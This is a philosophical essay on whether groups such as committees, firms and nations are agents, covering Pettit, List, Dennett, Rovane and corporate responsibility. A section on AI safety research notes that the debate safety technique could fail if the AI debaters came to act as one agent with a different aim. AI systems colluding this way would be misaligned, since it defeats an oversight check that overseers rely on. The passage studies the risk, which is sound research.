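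Members can't establish all of this by voting. A vote on how to vote needs a procedure of its own, and so does a vote on that procedure. Pettit concludes that members must follow some procedures without having voted for them, simply because that is how the group does things and nobody objects. A group therefore needs some norms before it can reach its first decision. Pettit's conclusion also partly answers Townsend's worry that people could not start reasoning as a group unless the group were already an agent. The players in the naming game arrived at a common name without any collective decision, and a way of running meetings might begin similarly.

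To follow the rule, Clara also has to think in a certain way. She could read the minutes as a historian would, note that the board expected silt and trusted dredging, and feel no pressure to conclude anything. She has a reason to accept that *we* should dredge only if she regards these as judgements that *we* hold. Pettit compares her to a woman who learns that a certain person believes one thing and also believes that a second follows from it. The woman has no reason to accept the second herself, or to give up one of those beliefs, until she realises that she is that person. But Pettit rejects the idea that two persons, Clara and the association, then argue it out inside Clara's head. Clara herself decides whether to put the association's judgement before her own, and she might refuse.

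### The argument for a group agent

Pettit argues that a group needs consistent judgements to pursue a purpose. An association that maintains a canal has to act on judgements about it, and over the years it builds up a record of them. Eventually a new vote conflicts with the record. If the association always follows the vote, it may hire a dredger one month and cancel it the next, and its actions will no longer serve its purpose. If it keeps its judgements consistent, it will sometimes hold a view that most or even all of its members reject. It then forms its views in light of one another, revises them when they clash and acts on the result, as agents do. Since it does this with views that are not its members' own, Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right.

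He makes the same point about intentions. When the chair of the worker-owned company counts the votes on the three premises and announces that the company will buy the guard, no worker yet intends it to. The workers form that intention because of the announcement. On Bratman's account of a walk to the bank, by contrast, the walkers' personal intentions come first and make up the shared one.

Pettit considers several reasons for thinking that the association only looks like an agent. One is that a mind has to consist of something inherently mental, but brain cells don't seem inherently mental either. Another is that a puppet can imitate an agent while somebody else controls it. The association, however, reaches its judgements by its own procedures. The meaning of those judgements is also clear, because its members express them in ordinary words. Another objection is that Pettit counts the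 same people twice, once as farmers and once as an association. He answers that the association couldn't exist without the farmers but can hold attitudes quite different from theirs.

He also concedes that the association has no senses or memory apart from its members' own, and that its judgements are all-or-nothing and cover only the matters its purpose requires. He calls such groups persons because they can answer for what they say and do, but persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

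The association's judgements still depend on its members. List and Pettit (2008), in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's judgement on a question depends on its members' whole sets of judgements, not just on what they think about that question. Suppose Dario replaces Clara on the board. Like her, he opposes dredging, but he thinks that the canal will stay clear and that dredging never works. Both boards oppose dredging by two to one. If they vote on the premises, the first board dredges and the second does not, because Dario and Bruno outvote Ana on whether dredging works. The members' views on dredging alone therefore don't determine what a board decides, but two boards whose members gave the same answers to all the questions, and followed the same procedure, must reach the same decision.

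How much this proves is open to dispute. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) grants that groups must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief about one matter can depend on what its members think about others. But it denies that facts about groups are therefore hard to reduce to facts about individuals, or impossible to predict from them. The board example supports this objection, because anyone who has the members' answers and knows the procedure can work out the board's judgement. The discursive dilemma is a serious problem for the summative view, since the board can hold what most of its members deny, but it does not rule out explaining the board's conduct solely in terms of Ana, Bruno, Clara and the rule they follow.

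### Offices, voices and promises

More than twenty years before the theorem, the philosopher Peter French argued in his 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person" that corporations are agents. He based this on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. Some of its rules set out levels of authority, and others, concerning policy and procedure, let people recognise a decision as the corporation's own, made for the corporation's reasons. Ana acts for herself if she rings a dredging firm because her cousin owns it, but if she signs the order after the board has voted in the proper way, the association has hired the firm. French held that a corporation with such a structure acts intentionally and can bear moral responsibility for what it does.

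French also insisted that a corporation speaks as a corporation, not for the people in it. He thought that its statements need have no connection with what its employees or shareholders believe. He disagreed with Justice Antonin Scalia, who, in the US Supreme Court's 2010 ruling *Citizens United*, described corporate political speech as the speech of many individuals who had given the leadership the right to speak on their behalf.

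In his 2023 list of five elements of group agency, Pettit explains how members could come to be guided by such a voice. The first two elements, the flexible pursuit of goals and the members' knowing acquiescence, already separate a club from the rescuers on the beach. The third is that members authorise a voice. Pettit takes this from Thomas Hobbes, who thought the simplest way for people to form a group agent was to appoint one spokesperson to settle its aims and beliefs and assign tasks. The spokesperson's statements create the group's attitudes rather than report existing ones. If Ana has this role and the others go along with her, the association intends to dredge because she says it does.

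Few groups have a single ruler. Hobbes's alternative was to follow the majority, but that leads to the discursive dilemma. So the fourth element is that members construct a voice, by the straw-vote procedure or something like it. The group's judgements won't match the majority's on every question, and in a case like the board's, the members can choose among several consistent ways to depart from the majority. That is why Pettit says a group has to make up its mind as it goes along.

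The fifth element is the capacity for commitment. Suppose Ana, speaking for the association, tells the dredging firm that it intends to hire a barge in March. An individual who failed to act on such a statement could say that she had misread her own mind or that she had changed it. The association can use only the second excuse, because Ana's statement is what gave it the intention. If the firm would have to turn down other work, it will want more assurance, and the association can then pledge to hire the barge, which gives up that excuse too. The association has a reason to keep its word, since a reputation for doing so makes others willing to deal with it. Pettit thinks a group can pledge an intention in this way but not a belief. The association cannot, for example, promise to go on expecting silt whatever the surveyors find.

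He says the first four elements might strictly be enough for a group agent, but any group that has them will inevitably have the fifth. A group can also make some commitments without words. Where everybody expects people and groups to tell the truth, keep promises and respect property, a group that raises no objection counts as having agreed to do so. Social norms can therefore bind the association itself as well as the farmers in it. If the association took a neighbouring village's water, it could not defend itself by saying it had never signed an agreement.

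### An agent or a well-run meeting

A rule for combining votes does not by itself meet any of List's three conditions for being an agent, so a sceptic could accept the theorem and still regard the board as a meeting with good rules. A spreadsheet can apply the premise rule to three people's answers and always produce consistent results without having any goals. Consistency also doesn't keep a group's judgements accurate. A board that voted thirty years ago that the canal was silting up, and has reasoned flawlessly from that judgement ever since, might still be paying to dredge a clean canal.

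The difference between a group agent and a well-run meeting should show when circumstances change. If a surveyor finds in January that the canal is almost clear, a board that was only a well-run meeting has nobody responsible for responding. For the association to respond as an agent, someone must have the job of bringing the survey to the board. The board must then reconsider whether the canal will silt up, and change its decision to dredge accordingly. Bruno then cancels the barge, or compensates the firm if the association has pledged to hire it. If Bruno has resigned, the new treasurer should do the same. Many committees are not organised in this way, but the Valencian irrigators seem to be, with their syndics, weekly court and special rules for droughts.

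A group doesn't have to disagree with its members to be an agent. If Ana, Bruno and Clara happened to agree about everything for ten years, the association would never hold a view that most of them rejected, but it would be just as able to dredge, make promises and change course. The dilemma matters because it shows that we can't simply infer a group agent's views from a poll of its members.

The straw vote raises the sceptic's hardest objection to answer, which is that the group itself does no thinking. When the board votes on the premises, its decision follows mechanically, which hardly looks like thinking. Ana, Bruno and Clara do think when they take a straw vote and argue over the result, but then the thinking is all theirs. Pettit accepts that the members remain in charge. But each member was consistent from the start, so none of them has a contradiction of their own to resolve. They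 are trying to repair a set of judgements that none of them holds, and they would have no reason to do so unless the association had to act on it.

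## Testing for group agency by predicting behaviour

A farmer downstream of an irrigation association may want to predict whether it will release water in August. Even if she has never met Ana, Bruno or Clara and doesn't know how the committee votes, she can consider what the association wants and what it knows about the river, and expect it to act accordingly. On one influential view, if such predictions are reliably correct, that is enough to make the association an agent, whether or not it does any thinking of its own.

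### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view mainly with people, animals and machines in mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working it out from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

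The farmer downstream can predict the association's behaviour in this way. The association exists to water its members' fields. The gauge upstream shows the river at half its usual height, and anyone in charge of a canal would have read it. So the association presumably expects a shortage, and it will probably keep its sluice shut in August.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He raises an obvious difficulty himself. If the lectern in his lecture room believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, then as a rational agent it would stay put, which it does. Dennett answers that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, the intentional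 stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

That seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. When the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Likewise, whether Ana signs the association's order for a dredger or her successor emails it, the barge will still come in March. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts behaviour is a matter of fact.

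Dennett doesn't think every question about beliefs has an answer. When people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. The same could be true of a committee whose votes have produced a discursive dilemma, if it hasn't resolved the contradiction.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a lightly edited conversation with the AI model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applies Dennett's test to agents composed of other agents, such as companies and their departments. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a "superagent" from agents who happen to be in the same place. In practice, he asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent.

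Kulveit claims that there is no good mathematical theory of such systems, and that this is a critical gap in AI safety. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when people wrote about conflict and cooperation in books on military strategy, gambling and ethics without a common framework. A good theory would represent the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents combine into a "contract" would fail, for example, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory would also have to represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between the whole and its parts, such as a superagent gaining agency at its members' expense.

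A commenter on Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which two agents don't always form a single agent together. Each of two players chooses heads, tails or a coin flip. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. If both players flip, each may have intent individually, since flipping is the best option for a player who thinks her opponent will thwart any definite choice. But flipping both coins would never be the single best option for an agent that controlled both players, because it could pick whichever result it liked most. The pair therefore has no collective intent when both flip, though it does when each chooses heads or tails.

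### Faithful summaries

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a much fuller theory in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start from causal models, which list variables and specify how each depends on the others, making it possible to work out the effects of changing one of them. Rainfall, for instance, affects the height of the river, which affects how far the farmers open their gates. In a causal game, some variables are decisions and others measure how well each decision-maker does. The version in the paper also has variables for the rules behind events, such as a farmer's policy of closing her gate when the river is low. Her policy can then change if crop prices or her neighbours' policies change.

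They combine this with causal abstraction, a way of deciding when a simple model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Suppose the detailed model represents forty farmers, and the simple one contains only "the association" and the water it takes. If the government taxes water, there are two ways to predict the total taken. One is to use the detailed model to work out how each farmer would respond, then add up the water they take. The other is to translate the tax into a change in what the association wants, then use the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the two methods always agree, both when nothing changes and after any change that can be translated.

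Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a faithful summary can replace it with a single agent. The summary must match the group's past behaviour and also correctly predict what the group would do if circumstances were different.

### Responding to a goal

In this theory, an agent is a decision whose policy responds rationally to a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The main standard of rationality is best response, which requires the policy to give the highest expected utility available, whatever the rest of the model is like. If prices or other people's policies change and a different policy would now do better, the agent must switch policies.

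Anything meets this definition if its utility function gives every outcome the same score. A stone then counts as a perfect agent, because nothing else it could do would score higher than lying still. This description can't be wrong about the stone's behaviour because it doesn't really predict any. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs in at least two situations. Pettit's sunflower would fail this test because it always follows the same rule for facing the light. His table-top robot might also fail if its program never changes, however well that program handles different bottles.

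The condition still admits some empty cases. A committee that arbitrarily rewrote its irrigation rules whenever the price of onions changed would satisfy it, again with a utility function that scores every outcome the same. So the test needs a utility function that both fits the group's behaviour and rules out things the group might have done.

### The actor and the critic

One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An actor-critic system has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring and is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor chooses actions and its score is the reward the critic predicts, so neither part optimises for the true reward.

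Suppose the world can end up in a good or a bad state. Action A leads to the good state 80 per cent of the time, and action B does so 30 per cent of the time. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic would rate A at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and B at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the actor picks A. If someone swapped the two reward probabilities, the ratings would become 0.34 and 0.69, and the actor would switch to B. A single agent that wanted the true reward would also pick A before the swap and B after it.

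Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of these probabilities. The proof resolves a puzzle about such systems. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the system as a whole seems to have one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the two parts could be treated as a single agent, but didn't show why this was legitimate.

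An association could similarly pay a surveyor for accurate forecasts of how much water each possible repair would save, and pay a foreman according to her forecast for the repair he chooses. The canal would then get the most useful repairs, even if neither of them cared about saving water.

### When sharing a goal is not enough

People who share a goal can still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has the same structure as the case of the two farmers, who would both do best on the upper stretch of the canal but cannot talk before choosing. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose the lower stretch, so the detailed model has two stable outcomes. An agent who controlled both farmers would always send them to the upper stretch, so the single-agent model has only that outcome and does not faithfully summarise the detailed one.

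The result changes if each farmer chooses as though the other will adapt to her choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Both farmers then go to the upper stretch, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Bacharach and Sugden's team reasoners would also go there, because they ask what "we" should do. The farmers' payoffs are the same in every case, so whether the pair counts as a collective agent depends on how its members reason.

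### When agency cannot emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition about when a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It applies if three things are true:

1. The single-agent model is a faithful summary in a strong sense, meaning that every change one could make in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
2. The policies of the members who make up the group's decision are fixed, whatever happens to the rest of the system.
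3. The summary never lumps together different values of the things that the group's decision directly depends on.

The reasoning is fairly simple. If no member's policy ever changes, the group's policy can't change either, and a non-trivial agent's policy has to.

The third condition is there because a careless summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose the farmers always open their gates to clear water and close them to muddy water, but the summary records only whether the river is high or low. If building work upstream makes high water muddier, the association will seem to have changed its policy on high water, though the farmers are still following the same rule.

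The proposition rules out little in human affairs, because most people adjust their conduct to prices, sanctions and one another. It matters more for ant colonies, which Pettit counts as agents. If ants follow completely fixed rules, a colony could not be a non-trivial agent in any single-agent model that meets the other two conditions.

### Scoring three voting rules

The theory also allows for degrees of collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but suffer from the world total. If a country emits q and the world emits Q, the utility of one of its citizens is

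aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers reduced the citizens' a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then emit under three voting rules:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG):** citizens report their preferences, with payments that make it worth their while to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
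- **Median voting:** the country adopts the middle vote.
- **Random dictator:** the country picks a citizen by lot and follows that person's preferences.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, AQ-style preferences replaced by its own numbers A, B and D. A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated changes how to translate the citizens' new preferences into the countries'. The researchers then tested the predictions on 500 further changes, against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The errors are averages over the tests, added up across the five countries:

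| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG was bound to do well. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the same form as each citizen's utility, so the single-agent model is correct and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is a better test, because nothing guaranteed that hundreds of voters would behave like one agent. The poor score for random dictators is harder to interpret, because the country does what one rational person wants each time, but nobody can predict who that person will be.

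Even the result for median voting is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. A country with this kind of utility function does best to emit

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q.

For any level of pollution, one can solve this equation to find a value of A/B that makes that level the rational choice. When D/B is 0.1, a country that emits 3 out of a world total of 20 is acting rationally if A/B is 10, and one that emits 4 out of 21 is acting rationally if A/B is 12.2. The researchers fixed D/B in advance, but the network could set each country's A/B to any value, using information about citizens everywhere. So in principle, it could have matched any regular relation between preferences and pollution, rational or not.

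The scores therefore show that countries are predictable under VCG and median voting, but not that this is because each acts like a single agent. Comparing the model with a network that predicted pollution directly would have tested that explanation better than comparing it with the no-change baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation only as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

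### Two searchers on a ring

Their theory meets one of Kulveit's requirements, since citizens and countries are both utility maximisers, but it doesn't yet describe a country that gains agency at its citizens' expense. Kulveit sees promise in active inference, which describes an agent as keeping a model of the world and acting to reduce its "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it finds. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) simulated two such agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells, one with sharp senses and the other with very poor ones. Each agent had its own target and one that they shared. The researchers ran four versions of the simulation, 180 times each. Letting the weaker agent learn from its partner's movements helped that agent, but not the system as a whole. Making the agents pursue only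 the shared target improved the system's score, and combining the two changes worked best for both. The paper lists shared norms as a further step, which would save agents from having to discover common goals, but the researchers did not simulate it. They also chose what the system "expects", which is that its members will be near food, and the system as a whole has no environment to sense or act on. So the model measures how well the pair performs, but gives little reason to think that the pair is an agent.

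### What successful predictions show

These tests suit AI systems because researchers can run the same AI agents again with different goals or instructions, which nobody can do with a state. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to debate, a safety technique in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate depends on the systems being real opponents, so it could fail if they came to act as one agent with a different aim. One limitation is that the theory describes agents whose policies have settled into equilibrium, while agents that are still learning may cycle through policies without settling.

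Changing the circumstances can also show that someone has merely read a goal into a group's behaviour. The villagers who burn grain every midsummer do so because they fear their neighbours will punish them if they don't. Their village seems to want to destroy grain, and an observer who saw only the yearly bonfires could not tell otherwise. But if the government banned fires, a village that wanted to destroy grain might tip it into the river, whereas villagers who had only feared punishment would probably keep it and feel relieved.

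Some philosophers doubt that we should ignore what happens inside a group. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) defends the idea that a group is an agent if others can interpret it as one, but argues that the main evidence for what the group believes and wants should be the attitudes of the members involved in its internal processes. This seems right for the association. If the farmer downstream learned that Bruno had just persuaded the committee to sell water, she should no longer rely on the river gauge alone to predict what the association will do.

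Members may also vote strategically, which can make predictions from the intentional stance unreliable. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to misreport their beliefs on questions they care less about, in order to get their way on others. Bruno, for example, expects the canal to silt up but thinks dredging is useless. If the board votes only on the premises, he can stop the dredging by claiming that he expects no silt. The board would then officially expect a clear canal, though two of its three members expect silt. An outsider who assumed that the association believed what its members had good evidence for would wrongly predict that it was saving for a bad winter. She could still treat it as an agent with a false belief, but to identify that belief she would have to learn how the board had voted and probably why.

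Even if the intentional stance predicted a group's behaviour perfectly, that might not settle whether the group is really an agent. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argues that certain groups literally are intentional agents, and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that treat them that way. *Interpreting Organizations* bases a similar conclusion on the claim that organisations have a rational point of view, from which they deliberate and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. Having such a point of view takes more than being predictable, and an actor-critic system might not have one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* is more cautious. Like List on firms, it treats explanatory success only as some evidence that talk of a group's beliefs isn't simply false, since false theories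 can also explain things well. A sceptic can accept this and still say that any truth in such talk is only about the members and how they work together.

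## Arguments that groups are not agents, and the replies

Someone can agree that it is useful to talk about what an irrigation association wants and still deny that the association is an agent. Critics have argued that the members' own agency accounts for everything the group does, that a group's attitudes cause nothing, that it is unfair to blame a group in its own right, and that a group has no experiences. The philosopher Carol Rovane, by contrast, accepts that there could be group agents, but doubts that their members would normally remain whole agents alongside them.

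### A forty-first agent

The simplest objection is that talk of group attitudes is a figure of speech. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. This summative view fails when a committee decides something most of its members have never heard of. Kirk Ludwig gives a better version of the objection, which doesn't depend on what most members think, in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017).

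Ludwig begins with sentences such as "José and Marta lifted the gate". This might mean that each of them lifted it, perhaps on different days, or that they lifted it together. Following Donald Davidson, Ludwig takes sentences about actions to be about events. On the first reading there were two liftings with one agent each. On the second there was one lifting, and José and Marta were both agents of it. Neither reading includes an agent composed of José and Marta.

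Institutions also give people roles. When Ana signs a builder's contract as chair, her signature counts as the association's because the members accept rules that give the chair this power. Ludwig calls this proxy agency. On his account, "the association hired a builder" is literally true because the farmers kept up the rules, the committee voted and Ana signed. Its truth doesn't require any agent beyond the forty farmers. Ludwig can also allow for changes in membership, since a sentence about what the association did in 1950 can be about whoever held the roles then.

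List can reply with his argument that explanations in social science need group agents. It relies on the principle that the best theories of a subject are the guide to what exists. For example, physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which gives us a provisional reason to think both are real. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

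Ludwig and List are partly answering different questions, since Ludwig asks what our sentences commit us to and List asks what our explanations need. They do disagree over the word "indispensable". A farmer downstream who knows nothing about the committee can't explain what the association does without the idea that it wants water, but someone who has read the minutes and knows the members probably can. List's defenders may answer that someone who knew everything about Ana's neurons could also explain what she does without mentioning her beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that she has none.

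This comparison doesn't quite work. An explanation in terms of Ana, Bruno and Clara still refers to what people believe and want, and it usually explains more fully why the association acted. An explanation in terms of neurons leaves out Ana's reasons. The charge of redundancy is therefore more plausible against small groups than against people. It is less plausible against an organisation with thousands of employees, where nobody could trace the members' reasons in practice, though Ludwig can say that this is a fact about observers and not about the organisation.

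### Whether the group's decision does any work

Jaegwon Kim asked how a desire could cause an arm to rise if something in the brain was already enough to raise it. The same question arises for groups. A new sluice gate arrived because three committee members raised their hands, Ana signed a form and a builder drove a lorry. The association's decision to buy a gate seems to add nothing to these causes. If the decision caused nothing, it explains nothing, and List loses his reason for believing in it.

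Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave an early answer, using the example of water that boils in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule struck the weak spot, but if it had missed, another would have hit it. The boiling therefore explains the crack in a way that the path of one molecule does not.

Christian List and Peter Menzies made this idea more exact in their 2009 paper "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle". They treat a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect, which requires two things:

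1. If the cause is present, the effect occurs.
2. If the cause had been absent, the effect would not have occurred.

Both tests concern the possible situations most like the actual one. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson tile. The tile's being red passes both tests, but its being crimson fails the second, because a tile that wasn't crimson might well have been scarlet, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

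Now suppose the association's committee of five votes on the new gate by simple majority. Ana, Bruno and Clara vote for it, and Dario and Elena vote against. Five people can vote in 32 ways, and 16 of those, including this one, produce a majority in favour. Suppose too that every member has a deputy, and that the engineer's report is so alarming that any deputy for Ana, Bruno or Clara would also have voted yes.

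| Possible cause | If present, does the gate arrive? | If absent, would it have arrived anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bruno and Clara vote for it | yes | yes, with a deputy's vote |
| The committee decides to buy it | yes | no |

Only the committee's decision passes both tests. The gate would still have been built if different people had been on the committee, so here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

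Whether individual actions, the group's decision or both make a difference depends on the case. If there were no deputies and Clara was wavering, the most likely alternative is that she voted no and the proposal failed. Then both the particular votes and the committee's decision made a difference. In other cases, only facts about an individual do. If the gate is green only because Bruno, the treasurer, placed the order and likes green, the committee's decision doesn't explain the colour, because the same decision under a different treasurer would have produced a grey gate.

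A critic may insist that real causes push things, and that only people and lorries push gates. But then Ana's beliefs would have trouble causing anything either. The more serious limit is that many things make a difference in this way without being anybody's attitude. A traffic jam makes drivers late whichever cars are in it. The village that burns grain every midsummer would still burn it if any one villager were replaced, so the custom makes the difference even if the village wants nothing. List and Menzies show that a group's decision can be a cause, but not that the group is an agent.

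### One point of view in place of many

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, argues that the people who form a group agent need not remain agents themselves while they act together, and typically don't. Most people who believe in group agents think the members do remain agents. Rovane uses "social phenomenon" to mean relations among distinct agents who recognise one another as agents, and in her view group agency usually involves only one agent.

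Her argument starts from the view that an agent is nothing more than a body of thoughts and actions held together by a commitment to rational unity. That means resolving conflicts among beliefs, accepting what follows from them, ranking options consistently and acting on a judgement of what would be best given everything within the agent's point of view. People take on this commitment because they have projects that need it, rather than having it simply by being born human. Some projects need unity across several lives, or within only part of one.

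Rovane's example is a philosophy department planning its PhD curriculum. If the professors just argue and vote, a student who asks why she must meet some requirement can be told only that the vote went that way. To have a real answer, the department must gather every relevant thought its professors have and work out what those thoughts jointly support. The thoughts then belong to the department's point of view and no longer to the one from which a professor runs her marriage or her own research. Her life now contains part of a large agent and also a separate agent that is "somewhat smaller than human size". Rovane calls this rational fragmentation and doesn't consider it a failing, since each agent may be perfectly rational.

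The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that a human being must be a single agent because each of us has only one body to act with. Rovane replies that bodily coordination is not rational unity. After surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres, patients soon move normally again, and animals that can't reason coordinate their limbs very well. She thinks it matters more that someone can plan to give a paper next January and then remember to do it, a kind of coordination that groups can manage too.

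Rovane allows one exception, which she takes from Rousseau. His citizens form a sovereign solely to protect each citizen's life and liberty, so every citizen can embrace its purpose as a means to her own ends, without any split in her life. Rovane isn't certain that such a sovereign is possible.

If she is right, social norms can't unify a typical group agent from within. When Bruno pays for dredging he opposes because he expects Ana to defer in her turn, he and Ana are relating to each other as separate agents. A treasurer who reasoned from the association's own point of view would pay because the association had concluded that dredging was best, just as a person acts on her own conclusions without waiting for a neighbour's approval. Norms could still help create such an agent, or govern its dealings with the smaller agents around it.

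Pettit's picture, in which Clara herself decides whether to put the association's judgement before her own, seems to fit most committees better. Bruno might weigh his duties as treasurer against his daughter's schooling in a single deliberation and resign, which is hard to explain if the two concerns belong to different agents. Rovane can reply that the smaller agent knows about the larger one and may choose to help it, as a parent can have reason to help a child master ballet without having any reason to master it themselves. But if the smaller agent can withdraw Bruno's help at any time, Bruno still seems to be in charge.

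Rovane's challenge may not apply to the irrigation association anyway. The association exists to water its members' fields, so each farmer can treat its purpose as a means to their own, as Rousseau's citizens do. Orchestras and research teams are harder cases because they pursue music or knowledge for its own sake. Rovane sees no middle ground there, but a violinist could surely count a fine performance among her own ends and pursue it with the orchestra. Strictly, Rovane needs to claim only that group agents of her kind are possible, even if none has ever existed. Her case that they are possible is much stronger than her case that they would be typical.

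### Whether a group can be to blame

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, who takes the case from Pettit, calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

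List accepts that the company is responsible, but he rejects the argument that it must be responsible because these gaps are bad. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which people are hurt although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. Nobody is to blame for that, even if we wish someone were. Someone who thinks that only individuals can be responsible may say the same of the ferry, to the extent that individuals were not at fault.

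Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) go further in rejecting corporate responsibility. They argue that if none of the people who brought about a corporate act are morally responsible for it, it doesn't follow that the corporation is, and that if those people are responsible, the corporation is excused. The first point seems right. The second is more doubtful, because one party's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. Two robbers who plan a raid together can each be fully to blame for it, so a manager's guilt doesn't by itself clear the company.

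List's positive case rests on three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency:** the agent can make judgements about right and wrong and be guided by them.
- **Relevant information:** it has what it needs to assess its choices in those terms, or reasonable access to it.
- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

The pedestrians in the stampede meet none of the three conditions. An association could meet the first if its committee has to consider whether a plan would wrong the village downstream, and drops any plan that would. It could meet the second by commissioning a survey. Critics most strongly dispute whether it could meet the third.

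Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a group lacks the autonomy needed to be responsible in its own right. Its members create it for their own purpose, which becomes the core of its values, and they design the procedures by which it reflects on what to do. A group may reach judgements that most of its members reject. Pettit takes this as a sign of the group's independence, but Hakli and Mäkelä take it as a sign of the members' control, because they say it happens only as a result of how the members set the group up. The group can also act only through members who intentionally do their parts and who each control their own actions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold such a dependent agent responsible in its own right. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also argue against responsibility for groups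 that combine people with machines.

"The members" in this argument are often different people at different times. A farmer in Valencia today did not design the water court and may feel unable to change its purposes. Even when each person controls a part, there may be no one who controls how the parts fit together. On the *Herald*, the captain assumed that the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise, and the man who should have shut them was asleep. Another crew working under the same system might have made the same mistake, which suggests, on List and Menzies's test, that the system made the difference.

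That makes the company a cause of the disaster, but blame also requires that the company could have recognized a moral reason and acted on it. A company with a working safety committee is plainly fit to be blamed when it ignores a warning. But List's account has the awkward consequence that the more chaotic a company is, the weaker the case that it is a moral agent at all, and the more the blame falls back on the people who let it get that way. Hakli and Mäkelä are right that someone should always ask who could have changed the system, but they haven't shown that the answer will always account for all of the blame.

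Lawmakers can act without settling this. A manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was sufficiently at fault. In 2007 the United Kingdom passed a corporate manslaughter law under which courts instead consider how an organisation's senior managers ran its activities. A fine under such a law might make ferries safer even if companies can't strictly deserve anything.

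### Whether the United States is conscious

Some people reject group agents because they can't believe that a company feels anything. In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that this confidence is misplaced, at least for materialists, who hold that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised.

Materialists generally agree that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be, even if their bodies were very unlike ours. Schwitzgebel describes two such species. One resembles a woolly mammoth, but has millions of insects in place of neurons. The other is a squid whose limbs can detach and swim off, while the parts of its brain in those limbs communicate by light signals. He thinks that if these creatures talked and planned as we do, it would be prejudice to deny them consciousness because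 one had insects for parts or the other had water between its parts.

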